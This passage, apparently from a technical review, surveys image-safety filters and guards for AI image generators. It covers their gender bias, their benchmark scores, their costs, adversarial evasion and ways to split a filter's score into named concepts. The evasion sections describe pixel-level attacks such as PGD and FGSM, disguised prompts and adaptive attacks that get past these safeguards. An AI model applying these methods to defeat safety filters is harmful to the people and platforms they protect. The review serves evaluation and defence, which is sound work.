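LAION's detector was 28 times as likely to flag a photograph of women as one of men. On COCO the gap was smaller, with the detector flagging 5.1% of photographs of women and 0.8% of those of men, while Stable Diffusion's checker flagged the two groups at almost the same rate. Most of the images the researchers inspected showed women doing everyday things such as playing sports, eating or posing for the camera. Gender may not account for the whole gap, because women and men in web photographs can also differ in clothing, pose and style of picture. The kind of photograph also matters, since the detector's rate for women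 was more than three times as high on GCC as on COCO.

A gap this size can skew training data when the detector is used to clean it. The GCC sample had 1.75 photographs of men for each photograph of women, and removing everything LAION's detector flagged would raise that ratio to 2.14. NVIDIA's default cutoff of 0.5 is stricter than the 0.7 used in the audit, so it would remove at least as many of the same photographs.

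The figures for skin tone are less reliable. GCC had only 1,048 photographs of people with darker skin, and each of the two CLIP-based filters flagged about 20 of them. Leu and colleagues advise caution with these figures, and they did not compare skin tones separately for women and men.

The paper's text and table differ on which CLIP-based filter did worst on children. The table fits the filters' overall error rates better, and it shows that Stable Diffusion's checker flagged 9.1% of the photographs of children. Many of the flagged photographs showed babies who were undressed or in nappies, but the researchers say the reason for the high rate is unclear. The checker's special-care adjustment for depictions of children is a possible cause that they do not discuss.

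Leu and colleagues also looked for the parts of each photograph that raised the score. For the CLIP-based filters, they hid random regions of the image, recorded how the output changed, and combined the results into a map. The maps for LAION's detector centred on faces, especially women's. In one photograph, the map highlighted a woman's face but not the much less clothed man beside her. The maps for Stable Diffusion's checker highlighted faces less and food more, including sausages and the holes in doughnuts. Leu and colleagues guessed that some of the checker's reference phrases, which they treated as still secret, described similar shapes. Their guess is plausible because the phrases that Rando and colleagues had recovered are all sexual.

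These maps are illustrations, and the researchers did not count how often each pattern occurred. The maps also show where the filter is sensitive but not why. A highlighted face could matter because of its apparent gender, make-up, expression or size in the frame.

The audit has no figures for missed images, so it can't show whether the convolutional network's low false alarm rate came from separating safe and unsafe images more accurately or from flagging fewer images of both kinds. But the network also has a gender gap, so the problem is not limited to CLIP. Two of the three classifiers that Riccio and colleagues tested also wrongly flagged female nudes in art more often than male ones.

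### Are vision-language guards more accurate?

The fairest comparison trains both kinds of filter on the same images. Qu and colleagues trained linear probes on CLIP embeddings, one for each UnsafeBench category, and fine-tuned LLaVA on the same data. On held-out UnsafeBench images, the probes scored 0.859 and LLaVA scored 0.844. On five outside datasets, the probes' average fell to 0.752, while LLaVA's was 0.836. CLIP's embeddings therefore held enough information for the probes to match the larger model on familiar material, but the boundaries the probes learned did not work as well on the outside datasets. LLaVA also uses CLIP to encode images, so its advantage probably comes from how it processes CLIP's output.

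Ready-made guards vary widely in performance. Piao and colleagues compared several of them with the older filters' published scores on UnsafeBench's sexual category. Stable Diffusion's 2022 checker scored 78.5 out of 100, ahead of Google's ShieldGemma 2 (72.9) and QwenGuard-7B (51.2). The researchers' own guard, SafeGuard-VL, scored 89.0 on this category and 72.2 over all nine categories they tested.

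However, small differences between papers mean little. ShieldGemma 2's developers reported 64.2 on the same category, while Panchal and colleagues measured 76.7. They suggest that the cutoff, the prompt wording or the exact set of test images could explain the gap. Prompt wording also matters for larger models. GPT-4V's overall F1 on UnsafeBench ranged from 0.61 to 0.71 across the three prompts Qu and colleagues used.

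SafeVision's clearest advantage is that it detects more kinds of harmful image. Xu and colleagues report that it identified 96.8% of a set of weapon images, compared with 67.0% for Q16 and 0% for LAION's detector, which was not designed to find weapons. The gap was narrower on a set of sexual images, where SafeVision identified 96.9% and LAION's detector 85.2%. A filter that passed every image would score above zero if the weapon set included safe images, so the weapon result seems to measure only how many harmful images a filter catches, not how many safe ones it wrongly blocks. On UnsafeBench, which includes both safe and unsafe images, SafeVision's accuracy was 71.4%, barely above GPT-4o's 70.3%. Some of SafeVision's developers work for Virtue AI, a vendor in this field.

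### What the guards cost to run

In 2024, classifying 1,000 images with GPT-4V cost Qu and colleagues about $20 and took 50 minutes. Smaller guards are cheaper but can still be slow. On one graphics card, Panchal and colleagues measured 4.1 seconds per image for LlavaGuard and 1.1 seconds for ShieldGemma 2. A small image-only classifier from the company Freepik took 0.016 seconds, and its F1 on sexual images was 81.1, between ShieldGemma 2's 76.7 and LlavaGuard's 84.6. (Panchal and colleagues work for a company with a competing product.)

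Some newer guards have closed much of this gap in speed. Xu and colleagues found that SafeVision took 0.065 seconds per image when it gave only a label, compared with 0.096 seconds for LAION's detector and 0.562 for Q16. But Q16 adds only two cosine comparisons to a CLIP embedding, so most of its time must be due to how the software was set up.

Explanations take longer, and SafeVision needed 0.313 seconds when it also gave a reason. Reasoning before a verdict does not always make the verdict more accurate, at least for text. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a guard that gave only a label judged AI responses better than one that reasoned first, and was about 150 times as fast. On images, the label-only guard did worse than the reasoning guard because it flagged too many.

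### When the policy changes

A medical site may allow a picture that a children's platform has to block. An embedding-based filter with fixed settings gives the same result on both, because the policy is not one of its inputs. The operator can tune a separate cutoff or train a separate head for each policy, whereas a vision-language guard can take the policy as text along with the image.

Most guards are bad at using the policy they are given. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,000 cases built from 265 images and 28 policies. Its main score uses pairs of cases with the same image but different correct verdicts, and gives credit only when the model gets both right, so a filter that ignores the policy would score 0. Llama Guard 4 scored 1.6 out of 100, ShieldGemma 2 scored 4.5, GPT-5.4 scored 45.5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 50.6.

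Song and colleagues trained their own guard on pairs like these, and it reached 72.1 at 0.16 seconds per image. Its F1 was 86.8 on the kinds of policy seen in training but 67.0 on new ones, where Gemini 3 Flash scored 74.2. Piao and colleagues found a more extreme case of this weakness. After ordinary supervised training on a policy that allowed everything, a model scored zero under each of four stricter policies because it had learned to label every image safe.

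### From the error to its cause

Closed-box tests can get closer to a cause by changing one thing at a time. In *SafetyPairs*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) used an image editor to make 1,510 unsafe images safe while changing as little as possible, for instance by removing an offensive symbol. They then gave eight vision-language models the original and edited images and the policy. The best model classified 73% correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. The most common mistake was to call both images in a pair safe.

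Helbling and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each pair, using the CLIP encoder inside LLaVA 1.5. The model was more likely to misjudge pairs with higher similarity. This suggests that the encoder is a source of the errors, and that guards built on CLIP can have the same weaknesses.

The same method could test the gender gap in LAION's detector by replacing a face and keeping the body, clothes and background. If the score fell, the tester would know that the face mattered. But a new face changes apparent gender, age, make-up and expression together, and CLIP blends all of these into the same 768 numbers. To find out which of them lowered the score, the tester would have to separate them in the embedding and measure what each one contributes.

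## How filters hold up against deliberate evasion

Those benchmarks and audits use images that nobody designed to fool a filter. An attacker can search for inputs a filter gets wrong, so one that makes few mistakes on ordinary images may still be easy to evade.

People can try to evade a filter by changing the image it checks or the prompt given to an image generator. An adversarial image has pixel changes too small for people to notice, but they change how the filter classifies it. Typographic attacks place written words in the picture. Both methods suit people who upload pictures to a platform. An adversarial prompt gets past the safety measures and still makes the generator produce an unsafe picture. Its writer cannot edit the pixels directly and has to rely on what the generator draws.

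Researchers make different assumptions about what the attacker knows. Meng, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Safety Tax*, assume a closed-box attacker, who can only send prompts and see the results. Das, Duddu and colleagues (2024), in *Espresso*, a paper on a CLIP-based filter, assume an attacker with identical copies of the generator and the filter. They consider this reasonable because the main components are public. They also argue that a filter that withstands direct changes to the image should withstand a real attacker, who controls only the prompt. With most embedding-based filters, attackers already have access to part of the filter, because the encoder is public and the operator can keep only the reference vectors or the trained head secret.

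### Small changes to the image

UnsafeBench uses adversarial images to test the seven classifiers whose weights are public. For each classifier, Qu and colleagues drew three random samples of 500 images that it had classified correctly. They then altered each image without changing any pixel value by more than 0.01, or 1% of the brightness range if values run from 0 to 1. One alteration was random noise. The other three, FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, use the classifier's own weights to find changes that push it towards misclassifying the image. FGSM makes a single adjustment, while PGD and DeepFool refine theirs repeatedly.

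The table gives robust accuracy, the share of correctly classified images that stayed correct, for photographs from the web:

| Classifier | Random noise | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 1.000 | 0.603 | 0.000 | 0.047 | 0.413 |
| LAION's detector | 0.999 | 0.603 | 0.001 | 0.423 | 0.507 |
| Q16 | 1.000 | 0.497 | 0.002 | 0.170 | 0.417 |
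| MultiHeaded | 1.000 | 0.707 | 0.001 | 0.321 | 0.507 |
| NudeNet (no CLIP) | 1.000 | 0.105 | 0.000 | 0.092 | 0.299 |
| LLaVA | 0.945 | 0.784 | 0.712 | 0.458 | 0.725 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.995 | 0.621 | 0.472 | 0.163 | 0.563 |

Random noise barely affected the four CLIP-based filters. PGD changed nearly every classification, leaving all four with a robust accuracy of at most 0.002 on web photographs and 0.001 on AI-generated pictures.

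Simple arithmetic explains much of the gap between random noise and optimised changes. Suppose an image has n pixel values, each of which can change by ε, and all of them affect the filter's score equally strongly, some upwards and some downwards. Random changes mostly cancel out, so their total effect is proportional to ε√n. Changes chosen to push the score in the same direction have an effect proportional to εn, which is √n times as large. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the optimised change would have about 388 times the effect of the random one. Real filters are not this simple, but the calculation shows how changes too small to see can move a score a long way.

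The published averages for the CLIP-based filters range from 0.36 to 0.51 across both kinds of image. They look much better than the PGD results because they include the noise test. For Stable Diffusion's checker on web photographs, the average is (1.000 + 0.603 + 0.000 + 0.047) / 4, or about 0.41. Without the noise test, it would be 0.22. Across all four filters and both kinds of image, the averages without the noise test range from 0.14 to 0.34.

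Even those figures overstate the filters' robustness, because an attacker can pick whichever method works on a given image. If two methods each fooled a filter on a different half of the images, the average robust accuracy would be 0.5, even though every image could be used to fool the filter. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper on defences that turned out to be weak, suggests scoring a filter on each image against the attack that works best for that image. By that measure, none of the four CLIP-based filters could score above 0.002.

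Qu and colleagues also use the averages to conclude that filters built on large pre-trained models are more robust than filters trained from scratch, because NudeNet had the lowest average. NudeNet did much worse than the CLIP-based filters against FGSM, but PGD defeated all of them almost equally.

CLIP-based filters were easier to fool with AI-generated pictures than with web photographs. Under FGSM, the robust accuracy of Stable Diffusion's checker fell from 0.603 on web photographs to 0.353 on AI-generated pictures, and the other three CLIP-based filters also did worse. Qu and colleagues found that classifiers tended to be less confident about AI-generated pictures. A picture classified with less confidence lies closer to the filter's decision boundary, so a smaller change can reverse the result.

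An attacker may also want a filter to block harmless images, which could make a service unusable. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, made four current vision-language guards reject harmless images, with a success rate of 84%.

### Whether vision-language guards are sturdier

Under PGD attacks, the two vision-language models in UnsafeBench kept a robust accuracy between 0.47 and 0.71, while that of the CLIP-based filters fell to almost zero. Qu and colleagues conclude that the vision-language models are more robust, though still vulnerable. They could not include GPT-4V because the three optimised attacks need access to a model's weights.

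The attacks had different objectives for the two kinds of classifier. With a conventional filter, the search only had to push the output away from the correct label. The same approach with a model that writes text might produce an answer unrelated to safety, so the researchers steered each of these models towards an answer stating the opposite verdict, and a separate language model classified the reply. They regard the two objectives as equivalent when there are only two possible verdicts. But making a model write a particular answer may be harder than moving one number across a threshold, and a failed search does not prove that no successful change exists.

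The DeepFool results support this doubt. PGD was always the stronger attack against the CLIP-based filters, but DeepFool was stronger against both vision-language models, on both web photographs and AI-generated pictures. It cut LLaVA's robust accuracy to about 0.46 and InstructBLIP's to as little as 0.16. PGD may therefore have been less effective against these models than it could have been. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, warns that standard attacks with default settings can perform poorly against a new kind of defence, and that attacks often fail because the tester made a correctable error in applying them.

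Fine-tuning LLaVA on UnsafeBench's images raised its robust accuracy under PGD to 0.926 on held-out images from the benchmark and 0.886 on an external set of AI-generated images. The training included no adversarial images. It may have moved typical images further from the decision boundary, or made the same attack less effective without removing the weakness. Qu and colleagues did not report the same test for the CLIP probes they trained on those images, so it is unclear whether the improvement came from the guard's design or its training data.

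Guards have done worse in other tests. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes Meta's evaluation of its guard, Llama Guard Vision. Optimised changes to images raised the share of harmful content that the guard misclassified from 21% to 70%. Each pixel could change by at most 8/255, about three times the limit in UnsafeBench.

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), a paper on detecting altered images, cites a 2026 study that reports attacks with nearly 100% success against GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attackers had no access to the models' weights, so keeping weights secret offers little protection. Attacks in this line of research usually aim to make a model misdescribe a picture, not to obtain a wrong safety verdict, but a model that misidentifies a picture's content is unreliable for deciding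 whether the picture is safe. UnsafeBench shows that two guards withstood some attacks better than CLIP-based filters did, but the later results give little reason to expect such guards to withstand a determined attacker.

### Prompts that get past the safety measures

Many unsafe prompts get past the filter without being disguised. Meng and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion on a standard set of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. The built-in image filter lowered the share of unsafe output only from 27% to 21%. It cut sexual pictures from 23% to 8% but violent ones only from 32% to 28%, as expected given that its listed concepts are all sexual.

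If a prompt filter covers the content, an attacker has to disguise the request. *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) divides adversarial prompts into two groups. Some replace explicit words with indirect ones and still read as ordinary language. Others contain odd symbols or fragments that look meaningless to people but have an embedding close to that of harmful content.

Qi and colleagues' defence, SafeGuider, examines the output of the generator's text encoder. The encoder splits a prompt into tokens (words or parts of words), adds a marker at the end and computes a vector for each token. The team found that the end marker's vector summarises the prompt, as expected from CLIP's training, which uses that vector as the embedding of the whole text. They also found that these vectors are distributed differently for harmless and adversarial prompts. A statistic that is 0 when two sets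 have the same distribution was 0.993 between harmless prompts and the prompts with odd symbols, and 0.496 between harmless prompts and the reworded ones.

Liu and colleagues found safe and unsafe prompts mixed together in CLIP's embedding space, but their safe prompts were close rewrites of the unsafe ones. Qi and colleagues took harmless prompts from a collection of image captions and adversarial prompts from attack datasets, so some of the separation they found may reflect differences in writing style.

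SafeGuider passes the summary vector to a small three-layer classifier, which makes it an embedding-based filter for prompts. Qi and colleagues trained the classifier on about 80% of a set of 19,860 prompts. They tested it on the rest, which contained familiar kinds of attack, and on datasets it had not seen. The table gives the percentage of sexual attack prompts that each filter missed, with two figures where there were two datasets:

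| Attack prompts | SafeGuider | Stable Diffusion's checker | OpenAI's moderation service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, reworded | 2.05 | 64.50 | 96.87 |
| Familiar, odd symbols | 1.12 | 53.09 | 30.34 |
| Unfamiliar, reworded | 5.48 and 2.78 | 40.28 and 35.50 | 91.00 and 33.00 |
| Unfamiliar, odd symbols | 0.01 and 0.46 | 7.37 and 28.75 | 25.93 and 70.18 |

SafeGuider also missed at most 1.40% of prompts on other unsafe themes, so its highest miss rate in any of these tests was 5.48%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Stable Diffusion's checker, which classifies the generated images. If an attack prompt produced a harmless image, the checker would be right to pass it, but the test would apparently count that as a miss.

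When SafeGuider flags a prompt, it searches for a version with some tokens removed that the classifier accepts and that keeps much of the original meaning, rather than refusing the request. The search adds about 12 seconds on average.

*SPOT* (Lee, Yoon and Kang, 2026) also rewrites risky prompts. A language model proposes and ranks safer versions, the generator draws a picture from the best one, and a vision-language guard checks the picture. If the picture fails, the system starts again, up to a fixed number of attempts. On the main test set, with no deliberate attack, 51% of pictures were unsafe without protection and 4% were unsafe with SPOT. Under four published attack methods, the share with SPOT rose to 5% or 6%.

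SPOT has an advantage over a filter that only accepts or refuses prompts, because it can rewrite a prompt to remove disguised wording before the generator receives it. The language model is also under strict instructions to produce a bright, cheerful scene suitable for very young children, even if that changes the mood the user asked for. When every attempt fails, as happened with 3.6% of prompts, SPOT delivers the last picture anyway, although refusing would be safer.

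A change of 0.01 or 0.02 is hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues give no error bars, and replacing the model SPOT uses to measure how similar two prompts are changed the result by as much. They also counted unsafe pictures with Q16 and NudeNet. On UnsafeBench, the two classifiers had a combined F1 of only 0.665 over the categories the two classifiers cover, so the true share of unsafe pictures could be quite different.

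Low miss rates are hard to interpret without the matching false alarm rates. SafeGuider's classifier flagged at most 0.70% of harmless captions, and SPOT left 97.7% of them unchanged. Lee and colleagues found that Latent Guard refused 13.5% of ordinary captions and that GuardT2I, another prompt filter, refused 32.9%. False alarms could be more common in practice, because captions describe everyday photographs in plain language and people often write image-generator prompts quite differently.

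### Known attacks and adaptive attackers

SPOT reports no test against an adaptive attacker, someone who knows the defence and tunes the attack to beat it. All four attack methods it tests predate SPOT. SafeGuider's tests on unfamiliar datasets have the same limitation. The datasets were new to the classifier, but their creators didn't know about SafeGuider, so they couldn't have tailored the data to evade it.

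Tests with known attacks measure how often a filter fails on inputs chosen without knowledge of it, while adaptive tests measure how often an attacker who knows the filter can find an input that defeats it. The failure rate will usually be higher in adaptive tests, because the attacker can use all the known attacks as well as new ones. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* therefore calls resistance to non-adaptive attacks necessary but not sufficient. Google's report *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) treats non-adaptive tests as a baseline, because a capable attacker would optimise against the deployed defence. UnsafeBench's optimised changes are closer to an adaptive test, since the researchers calculated them from each classifier's weights.

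Qi and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker with full knowledge of the generator and SafeGuider. They counted an attack as successful only if the prompt passed the classifier and the resulting picture was explicit. A set of existing attack prompts succeeded 87.22% of the time without SafeGuider and 0.46% with it. The researchers then modified a published attack to target both evasion and harmful output, and varied the balance between them. When evasion was the only aim, 7.34% of the prompts passed, but only 13.33% of those produced explicit pictures, for an overall success rate of 0.98%. The most effective balance for the attacker had an overall success rate of 1.84%.

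Getting a prompt past the filter conflicts with producing an unsafe picture, because the text encoder's output guides both the classifier and the generator. Removing the unsafe meaning from the prompt's embedding tends to remove it from the picture too. Adversarial images avoid this conflict, since people still see the same picture however far its embedding moves. This may partly explain why the adaptive attack on SafeGuider gained so little while PGD defeated every CLIP-based image filter.

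But the result is not strong evidence that SafeGuider is secure. The reported percentages fit a test set of 218 prompts, which would mean that successful attacks rose from one to four. With so few successes, sampling error means the true success rate could be almost 5%. SafeGuider's developers also designed the attacks themselves. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen published defences whose developers had also tried adaptive tests. They found that no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and concluded that each defence needs an attack designed for it. Independent attempts to defeat SafeGuider would therefore be more convincing than its developers' own test.

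Das and colleagues designed Espresso with adaptive attackers in mind. They took existing attacks by "naïve" attackers, who are unaware of the defence, and modified them to account for it. Espresso compares each picture with two phrases, one unacceptable and one acceptable, much as Q16 does. A filter that checks only the unacceptable phrase can fail whenever the embedding moves away from it, in any direction. To evade a filter that uses both phrases, an attacker also has to bring the embedding closer to the acceptable phrase than to the unacceptable one.

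They then fine-tuned CLIP to push the two phrases apart. On pictures made from adversarial prompts, this widened the average gap between the two similarities by 64% for nudity and 56% for violence, but by less than 1% for the film character Captain Marvel. With a wider gap, an attacker has to move the embedding further but may still succeed.

A per-prompt success rate also understates what a persistent user can achieve. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, a user who made 50 attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and an operator can limit their number by suspending accounts after repeated violations.

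## How an embedding and a filter's score can be split into named concepts

Benchmarks and attacks measure how often a filter fails, but they do not show what in a picture raised or lowered its score. An auditor can investigate this by rewriting the embedding as a sum of named vectors, perhaps one for skin and one for beaches, and calculating how much each vector adds to the score. For many filters, this calculation takes one line of algebra, but choosing the vectors and naming them correctly is much harder.

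### The arithmetic of a score

Call the embedding z. A dictionary contains feature vectors d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, and a decomposition gives each image coefficients a₁, a₂, a₃ for how strongly each feature is present. The part that this sum fails to rebuild is the residual, r:

z = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + r

*Concepts from Representations* (2026) writes CLIP's image embeddings in this form. A linear probe scores an image by w · z, where w is the probe's vector of weights. Replacing z with the sum gives

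w · z = a₁(w · d₁) + a₂(w · d₂) + a₃(w · d₃) + … + w · r

Each feature adds its coefficient times w · d to the filter's score, where w · d measures how closely the feature's direction d agrees with the filter's direction w. Even a feature that is very strong in an image contributes nothing if d is at right angles to w. An auditor can calculate w · d for every feature in the dictionary before looking at any image, which gives a first list of concepts the filter may track.

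The equation holds for any dictionary, because r contains whatever the other terms miss. If someone swapped the labels "skin" and "beach", the contributions would still add up to the score, so a correct total is no evidence that the names are right.

The idea is older than CLIP. *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) divided an image classifier's output among concepts by splitting the classifier's weight vector w instead of the image's features. This also leaves a residual, but in the weights, as *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) explains. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) splits the image's features and counts the leftover directions as one more concept, so the list of contributions is always complete.

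Take an invented filter that blocks any picture scoring above 0.25. A holiday photograph scores 0.28:

0.15 (skin) + 0.12 (swimwear) − 0.02 (beach) + 0.03 (residual) = 0.28

Removing the skin term lowers the score to 0.13, and removing the swimwear term lowers it to 0.16, so removing either one unblocks the picture. Neither concept would be enough to block it alone. Removing the beach term raises the score to 0.30, because that term was lowering it. Removing the residual, the part of the score that nobody has named, leaves a score of exactly 0.25 from the three named concepts. This is not above the threshold, so the picture passes.

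These removals change the vector, not the photograph. Painting a coat over the swimwear in the photograph would also hide skin and might change the embedding in other ways.

### Cosines, paired poles and curved boundaries

A cosine score divides the dot product by the lengths of z and w. For a given picture, those lengths are the same for every term, so the contributions still sum to the score. But removing a feature also shortens z, so every remaining term is divided by a smaller number.

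Suppose the photograph's embedding and w both have length 1. The skin, swimwear and beach parts of the embedding have lengths 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the residual has length 0.66, and all four parts are at right angles to one another. The two kinds of filter then give these scores:

| Part removed | Weighted sum | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Skin | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Swimwear | 0.16 | 0.17 |
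| Beach | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Residual | 0.25 | 0.33 |

When the filter uses the cosine, removing the residual no longer unblocks the picture. The residual contributes much of the embedding's length but little of its dot product with w, so the embedding matches the filter's concept more closely without it. An auditor of a cosine filter therefore has to recompute the length after each removal instead of just subtracting a contribution from the score.

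Stable Diffusion's checker needs 17 such sums, one for each reference vector. A picture that crosses two thresholds stays blocked until both scores fall below their thresholds. Q16 is simpler because it is equivalent to a linear probe with a threshold of zero. The length of the image's embedding does not affect Q16's verdict, so plain subtraction predicts the verdict correctly.

LAION's detector is nonlinear, so it has no single w, which makes its score harder to split between concepts. Suppose an invented detector outputs skin plus swimwear minus 0.20, or zero if the result is negative. The photograph gets 0.15 + 0.12 − 0.20 = 0.07. Removing either concept brings the output to zero, so each appears responsible for the whole 0.07, and the two shares add up to twice the output.

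For a detector like this, an auditor can replace w with the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with each coordinate of the embedding, starting from one particular image. The resulting local contributions describe small changes to that image and may be wrong for large ones, and deleting a feature is often a large change. It is safer to delete the feature, rebuild the embedding and run the detector again, although with several features the result can depend on the order in which the auditor removes them.

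### Fitting an embedding with words

Bhalla and colleagues built SpLiCE, a method that rewrites a CLIP image embedding as a short list of weighted words. It needs no training because its dictionary consists of CLIP's own text embeddings.

The vocabulary comes from the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image-text pairs. It started as the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases in the captions, after samples marked NSFW were removed. Entries were then dropped if their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with another entry's or, for phrases, with the average of their two words' embeddings.

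CLIP's text and image embeddings occupy separate cones, and the cosine between an image and a caption is usually close to zero. A sum of word embeddings would therefore never come close to an image embedding. SpLiCE corrects for this by subtracting the average image embedding from the image's embedding and the average word embedding from each word's, then rescaling every vector to length 1. After this centring, the average cosine is zero within each group and between them.

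SpLiCE then looks for the coefficients that minimise

|z − (a₁d₁ + … + a₁₅₀₀₀d₁₅₀₀₀)|² + 2λ(a₁ + … + a₁₅₀₀₀), with no aᵢ below zero

The squared term measures how far the weighted sum of the words is from the centred embedding. The other term penalises the total weight at a rate set by λ, which pushes most coefficients to exactly zero. Bhalla and colleagues recommend settings that leave 10 to 30 words per image, partly because earlier research found that people best follow explanations with fewer than 32 concepts.

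The method excludes negative coefficients because most concepts, such as "tiger", have no opposite. "Night" might be expressed as negative "day", but even real opposites turned out not to be each other's negatives in CLIP's space. Allowing negative coefficients made the reconstructed embeddings slightly more accurate, but the words matched human captions less well.

Centring adds a constant to the audit equation. If m is the average image embedding and s is the length of z − m, the full score is

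w · z = w · m + s × (a₁(w · d₁) + a₂(w · d₂) + … + w · r)

The term w · m is the same for every picture, so it works like a shift of the threshold. The penalty on total weight also makes the fitted coefficients too small, so SpLiCE rescales the rebuilt vector to compensate. An auditor who skipped the rescaling would understate the contribution of every named concept and attribute the difference to the residual.

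### Words the vocabulary lacks

Leaving out NSFW captions is reasonable for a general-purpose tool but awkward for a safety audit, because explicit terms are most common in those captions. Some related words remain, such as "bra", "swimwear" and "underwear", which Bhalla and colleagues found among the concepts in one image collection. But the standard vocabulary may have no good match for many phrases in Stable Diffusion's checker.

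When the vocabulary has no word for a concept, the fit either leaves the concept in the residual or approximates it with the nearest available words. The second outcome is more misleading. For example, an explicit picture might be described mostly as "swimwear" and "skin", and the auditor would record a false alarm even though the filter was right to block the picture.

Users can extend the vocabulary. When Bhalla and colleagues added the names of ImageNet's categories, such as "red-breasted merganser", accuracy on ImageNet rose considerably. A safety team could likewise add the filter's listed concepts and the terms in its own policy. This helps to measure concepts the team already suspects, but does less to uncover unexpected ones, because somebody has to think of a word before adding it.

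### Why good accuracy can hide a poor fit

SpLiCE keeps most of CLIP's ability to classify images. With 20 to 35 words per image, accuracy fell only from 0.67 to 0.66 on a dataset of scene photographs, but from 0.92 to 0.83 on one of everyday objects. SpLiCE reproduces the embeddings much less accurately. The rebuilt vectors' cosine similarity to the originals was often no higher than that of vectors rebuilt from 15,000 random directions.

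Bhalla and colleagues think the missing part is mostly information that can't be put into words. Either way, a classifier can do without it more easily than a filter can. A classifier picks the category with the highest similarity, so an error that lowers every similarity by 0.05 doesn't change its choice. Stable Diffusion's checker compares the similarity with a fixed threshold, so an error of 0.05 could easily reverse its result.

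The accuracy also depends on the encoder and the settings. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) ran SpLiCE with its default settings on an older, convolutional version of CLIP, and accuracy on 100 ImageNet categories fell from 0.693 to 0.389. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) found that embeddings from ViT-L/14 were harder to rebuild from a given number of concepts than those from the smaller ViT-B/32, which Bhalla and colleagues used for most of their experiments. Both Stable Diffusion's checker and LAION's detector use ViT-L/14.

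Ozdemir and colleagues offer an alternative in which the contributions have no residual. Their method learns one matrix that converts both the image's embedding and the label's embedding into concept scores, then multiplies the two scores for each concept and adds up the products. Accuracy on the same test was 0.682, close to CLIP's. However, the products add up to the score of a substitute for CLIP, not to CLIP's cosine, so the gap between the two scores takes the place of the residual. The substitute is trained to reproduce CLIP's preferences among labels, which does not guarantee that its score will fall on the same side of a fixed threshold as CLIP's. Making the substitute follow CLIP more closely also introduced concepts unrelated to the picture.

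SpLiCE works on embeddings of text as well as images, so it could help with filters whose criterion nobody can read. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) uses it to compare text prompts before and after training adjusts them. Q16's two poles are also prompts adjusted by training. The paper does not test whether changing the named concepts changes a classifier's decisions, so its word lists describe the prompts without establishing what causes those decisions.

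### Learning the dictionary from data

A sparse autoencoder needs no vocabulary, because it learns the feature vectors from a large set of embeddings. It computes

a = ReLU(W_enc(z − b) + b_enc)

ẑ = W_dec a + b

The matrix W_enc turns an embedding into one number per possible feature, and the ReLU function sets negative numbers to zero. The columns of W_dec are the feature vectors d₁, d₂ and so on. The rebuilt embedding is ẑ, and r = z − ẑ. The vectors b and b_enc are learned offsets. In an audit, w · b is another constant that every picture shares.

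Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to keep this loss low:

loss = |z − ẑ|² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + …)

This is nearly the same trade-off as in SpLiCE, except that the feature vectors are now learned instead of fixed. Penalising the total weight again makes the coefficients too small. A common alternative, TopK, removes the penalty and keeps only the k largest coefficients. Every picture then gets the same number of features, whether it shows a plain wall or a crowded street.

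Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid choosing a single k. During training their model rebuilds each embedding several times, from its 64 strongest features, then from its 128 strongest, and so on up to all 6,144. The loss is a weighted sum of the errors:

loss = α₁|z − ẑ₁|² + α₂|z − ẑ₂|² + α₃|z − ẑ₃|² + …

The strongest features must roughly reconstruct the embedding on their own, which favours broad concepts, while weaker features add detail. After training, the user can keep as many features as the image requires.

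The rebuilt embeddings are very close to the originals. On ImageNet pictures encoded with ViT-L/14, the average cosine similarity was 0.997 when the weights α favoured small sets of features and 0.999 when all the weights were equal. A TopK model limited to 64 features left 17% of the variation in the embeddings unexplained, while both hierarchical versions left less than 1% unexplained.

### Features without names

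A learned feature is a direction without a name, so researchers must work out which concept it represents. Zaigrajew and colleagues compared each feature vector with CLIP's embeddings of words and accepted a name if it passed three checks. The cosine similarity had to exceed 0.42, the best word had to match at least twice as well as the second-best word, and each feature could keep only its strongest concept. They report over 120 verified concepts. In the version they used for most demonstrations, 140 of the 6,144 features passed.

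That version sets about 83% of its coefficients to zero for a typical picture, which leaves roughly 1,050 active features. Even if all 140 named features were active, some 900 others would have no verified name. Zaigrajew and colleagues suspect that weak coefficients mostly help with reconstruction and do not represent concepts. But 900 contributions of 0.0001 with the same sign add up to 0.09, enough to decide many verdicts. The audit would therefore leave a large part of the score unexplained, even with a tiny mathematical residual.

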